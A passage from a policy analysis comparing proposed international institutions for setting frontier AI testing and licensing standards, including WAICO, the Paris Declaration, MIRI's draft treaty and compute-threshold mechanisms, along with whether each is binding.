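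The signatories want more uniformity than this clause provides. They plan a common framework for evaluating frontier models, with shared technical standards, and have agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They also want a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and benchmarking tools. Authorities that used it would at least be choosing from the same set of methods.

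Some of the developers' promises are already fairly specific, such as the promise to put in place a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Their promise to support outside evaluation is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements.

A licensing treaty could still let each state decide which testing standards to recognise, but set a minimum level of protection. A clause might read: "Each Party may recognise any testing standard that gives at least the same protection as the standard adopted by body X." Without such a minimum, a state could recognise its largest developer's existing practices as the standard.

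Nobody has tried any of these arrangements on frontier AI, so this comparison relies on their design:

| Who writes the standards | Expertise | Speed | Control by states | Exposure to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | High if companies cooperate | Meant to be fast, but with no fixed timetable | Depends on who sits on the board | High, because it relies on companies' knowledge |
| ISIA | High at first, but hard to maintain | Immediate in an emergency | Strong, through the Council and Conference | Low for companies, higher for governments |
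| Network of AI institutes | High in a few countries | Probably fast | Strong for members, weak for others | Moderate, because institutes need developers' cooperation |
| National authorities | Very uneven | Fast for one state, slow for a common standard | Complete | High where one developer dominates |

### The call for a new institution

Two months before the Paris meeting, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission asked for more international control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States and China, where most frontier developers are based, were not among them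 when Finland published the text on 21 September 2026.

The signatories ask UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The request does not specify who would draft the standards, whether states would have to follow them, or who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold. Either an IAIO or an ISIA could fit the description.

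They do not want to wait for the institution, so they ask companies to adopt mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and governments to coordinate common standards in the meantime. If national regulators agree on tests first, a later institution might be able to adopt standards that already work, but those standards might also reflect the preferences of the governments that took part early.

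### China's new organisation and technical standards

China has already created an organisation whose tasks include standards, at least on paper. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 countries signed the agreement to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos and Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed both this agreement and the Call for Control, so the two camps overlap.

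Article 3 of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) agreement limits the organization to civilian AI, according to an article-by-article review by the law professor Magliveras (2026). Its listed functions include aligning and coordinating members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. The RCC, which brings together communications authorities in former Soviet states, also describes harmonising technical standards as one of WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

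WAICO could align standards without writing them, by encouraging members to adopt existing ISO/IEC standards or to vote together at ISO and IEC, where a dozen national bodies could block an AI standard. It could also draft its own standards. Neither aligning nor writing standards would require a member to license frontier developers.

A Council of all members makes decisions and must try to reach consensus before it votes. A vote needs a quorum of two thirds of the members and a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Among the original 29 signatories, the quorum would be 20, so a decision would need at least 14 votes if no one abstained. Magliveras puts the minimum at 13, but two thirds of 20 is slightly more than that. With 38 members, the minimum would be 18 votes, still less than half the membership.

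The funding rules may matter more for the content of standards. WAICO can accept money from companies and individuals as well as governments, provided the Council approves and the contribution does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn revenue from cooperative projects. A developer could therefore help fund the body aligning the standards that the developer has to meet. Council approval offers some protection, but a ban on contributions from companies that need a licence would offer more.

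China's priorities seem to lie elsewhere for now. 曹 and 孙 (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, quote a foreign ministry spokesperson who emphasised practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The spokesperson also said the number of WAICO's founding members had risen to 38. Magliveras doubts that Western states will join. Without them, WAICO would lack several of the countries where companies train frontier models.

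### Which of these texts bind anyone

Only the WAICO agreement is a treaty that governments have signed, and it needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first country to do so, leaving two more ratifications needed. Until the agreement enters into force, states that have signed or ratified it have no duty to carry it out, though international law generally requires them not to defeat its purpose.

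Three ratifications is a very low threshold. If only three states belonged to WAICO, two would make a quorum, and one of those two could decide alone if the other abstained. Magliveras warns that such an organisation would be little more than a bilateral arrangement. Magliveras also says WAICO might later produce binding principles without a new treaty. That would go far beyond aligning and coordinating. A member that disliked the result could leave with a year's notice.

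The Paris Declaration and the Call for Control are political statements. Signatories that ignore them may suffer politically, but no treaty body or court can order them to comply. If a national authority makes a standard binding, the obligation comes from national law, not from the Paris Declaration. The IAIO, MIRI's draft and the conditional treaty are researchers' proposals and are not binding on anyone.

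### Which tasks suit an outside body

The proposals agree more on how to measure training than on who should have authority over the standards. Experts can settle how to count training operations without deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under MIRI's draft, for instance, an inspector would count operations in either a common 16-bit format or the format the developer used, whichever gives the higher total. A government has little reason to dispute such a rule unless it wants to hide a training run.

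The power to stop a developer is where they differ most. Here WAICO is included for comparison, although it is not a licensing proposal.

| Text | Tasks for an outside body | What states keep |
|---|---|---|
| IAIO proposal | Write minimum standards and audit states | Licensing, penalties and trade bans |
| MIRI's draft | Propose thresholds, change them for 30 days and verify compliance | Approval of lasting changes and of surprise inspections |
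| Conditional treaty | Oversee audits and order pauses | Agreement on the treaty's compute threshold |
| Paris Declaration | Make test methods and results more comparable | The choice and enforcement of standards |
| WAICO agreement | Align and coordinate technical standards | Licensing and enforcement |

Setting a compute threshold involves both judgement and measurement, but a treaty could separate the two. The parties could choose the level of risk by requiring a licence for any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP in the year of signature. An outside body would then measure how much training efficiency had improved since and publish the equivalent threshold each year. If efficiency tripled annually, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two, without a vote.

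The body might not need to learn any company's methods to do this. Trager and colleagues point out that regulators can estimate efficiency by comparing the compute used to train models with the models' benchmark scores. Developers could distort the estimate by training for the benchmark or under-reporting their compute, so the body would need a right to check for both. The parties might also limit how far the body could move the number between their meetings, for example to a factor of ten.

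No formula turns a capability test result into a pass mark, so the division cannot be as clean for these tests. States would have to either vote on the pass mark themselves or accept the judgement of whoever wrote the test.
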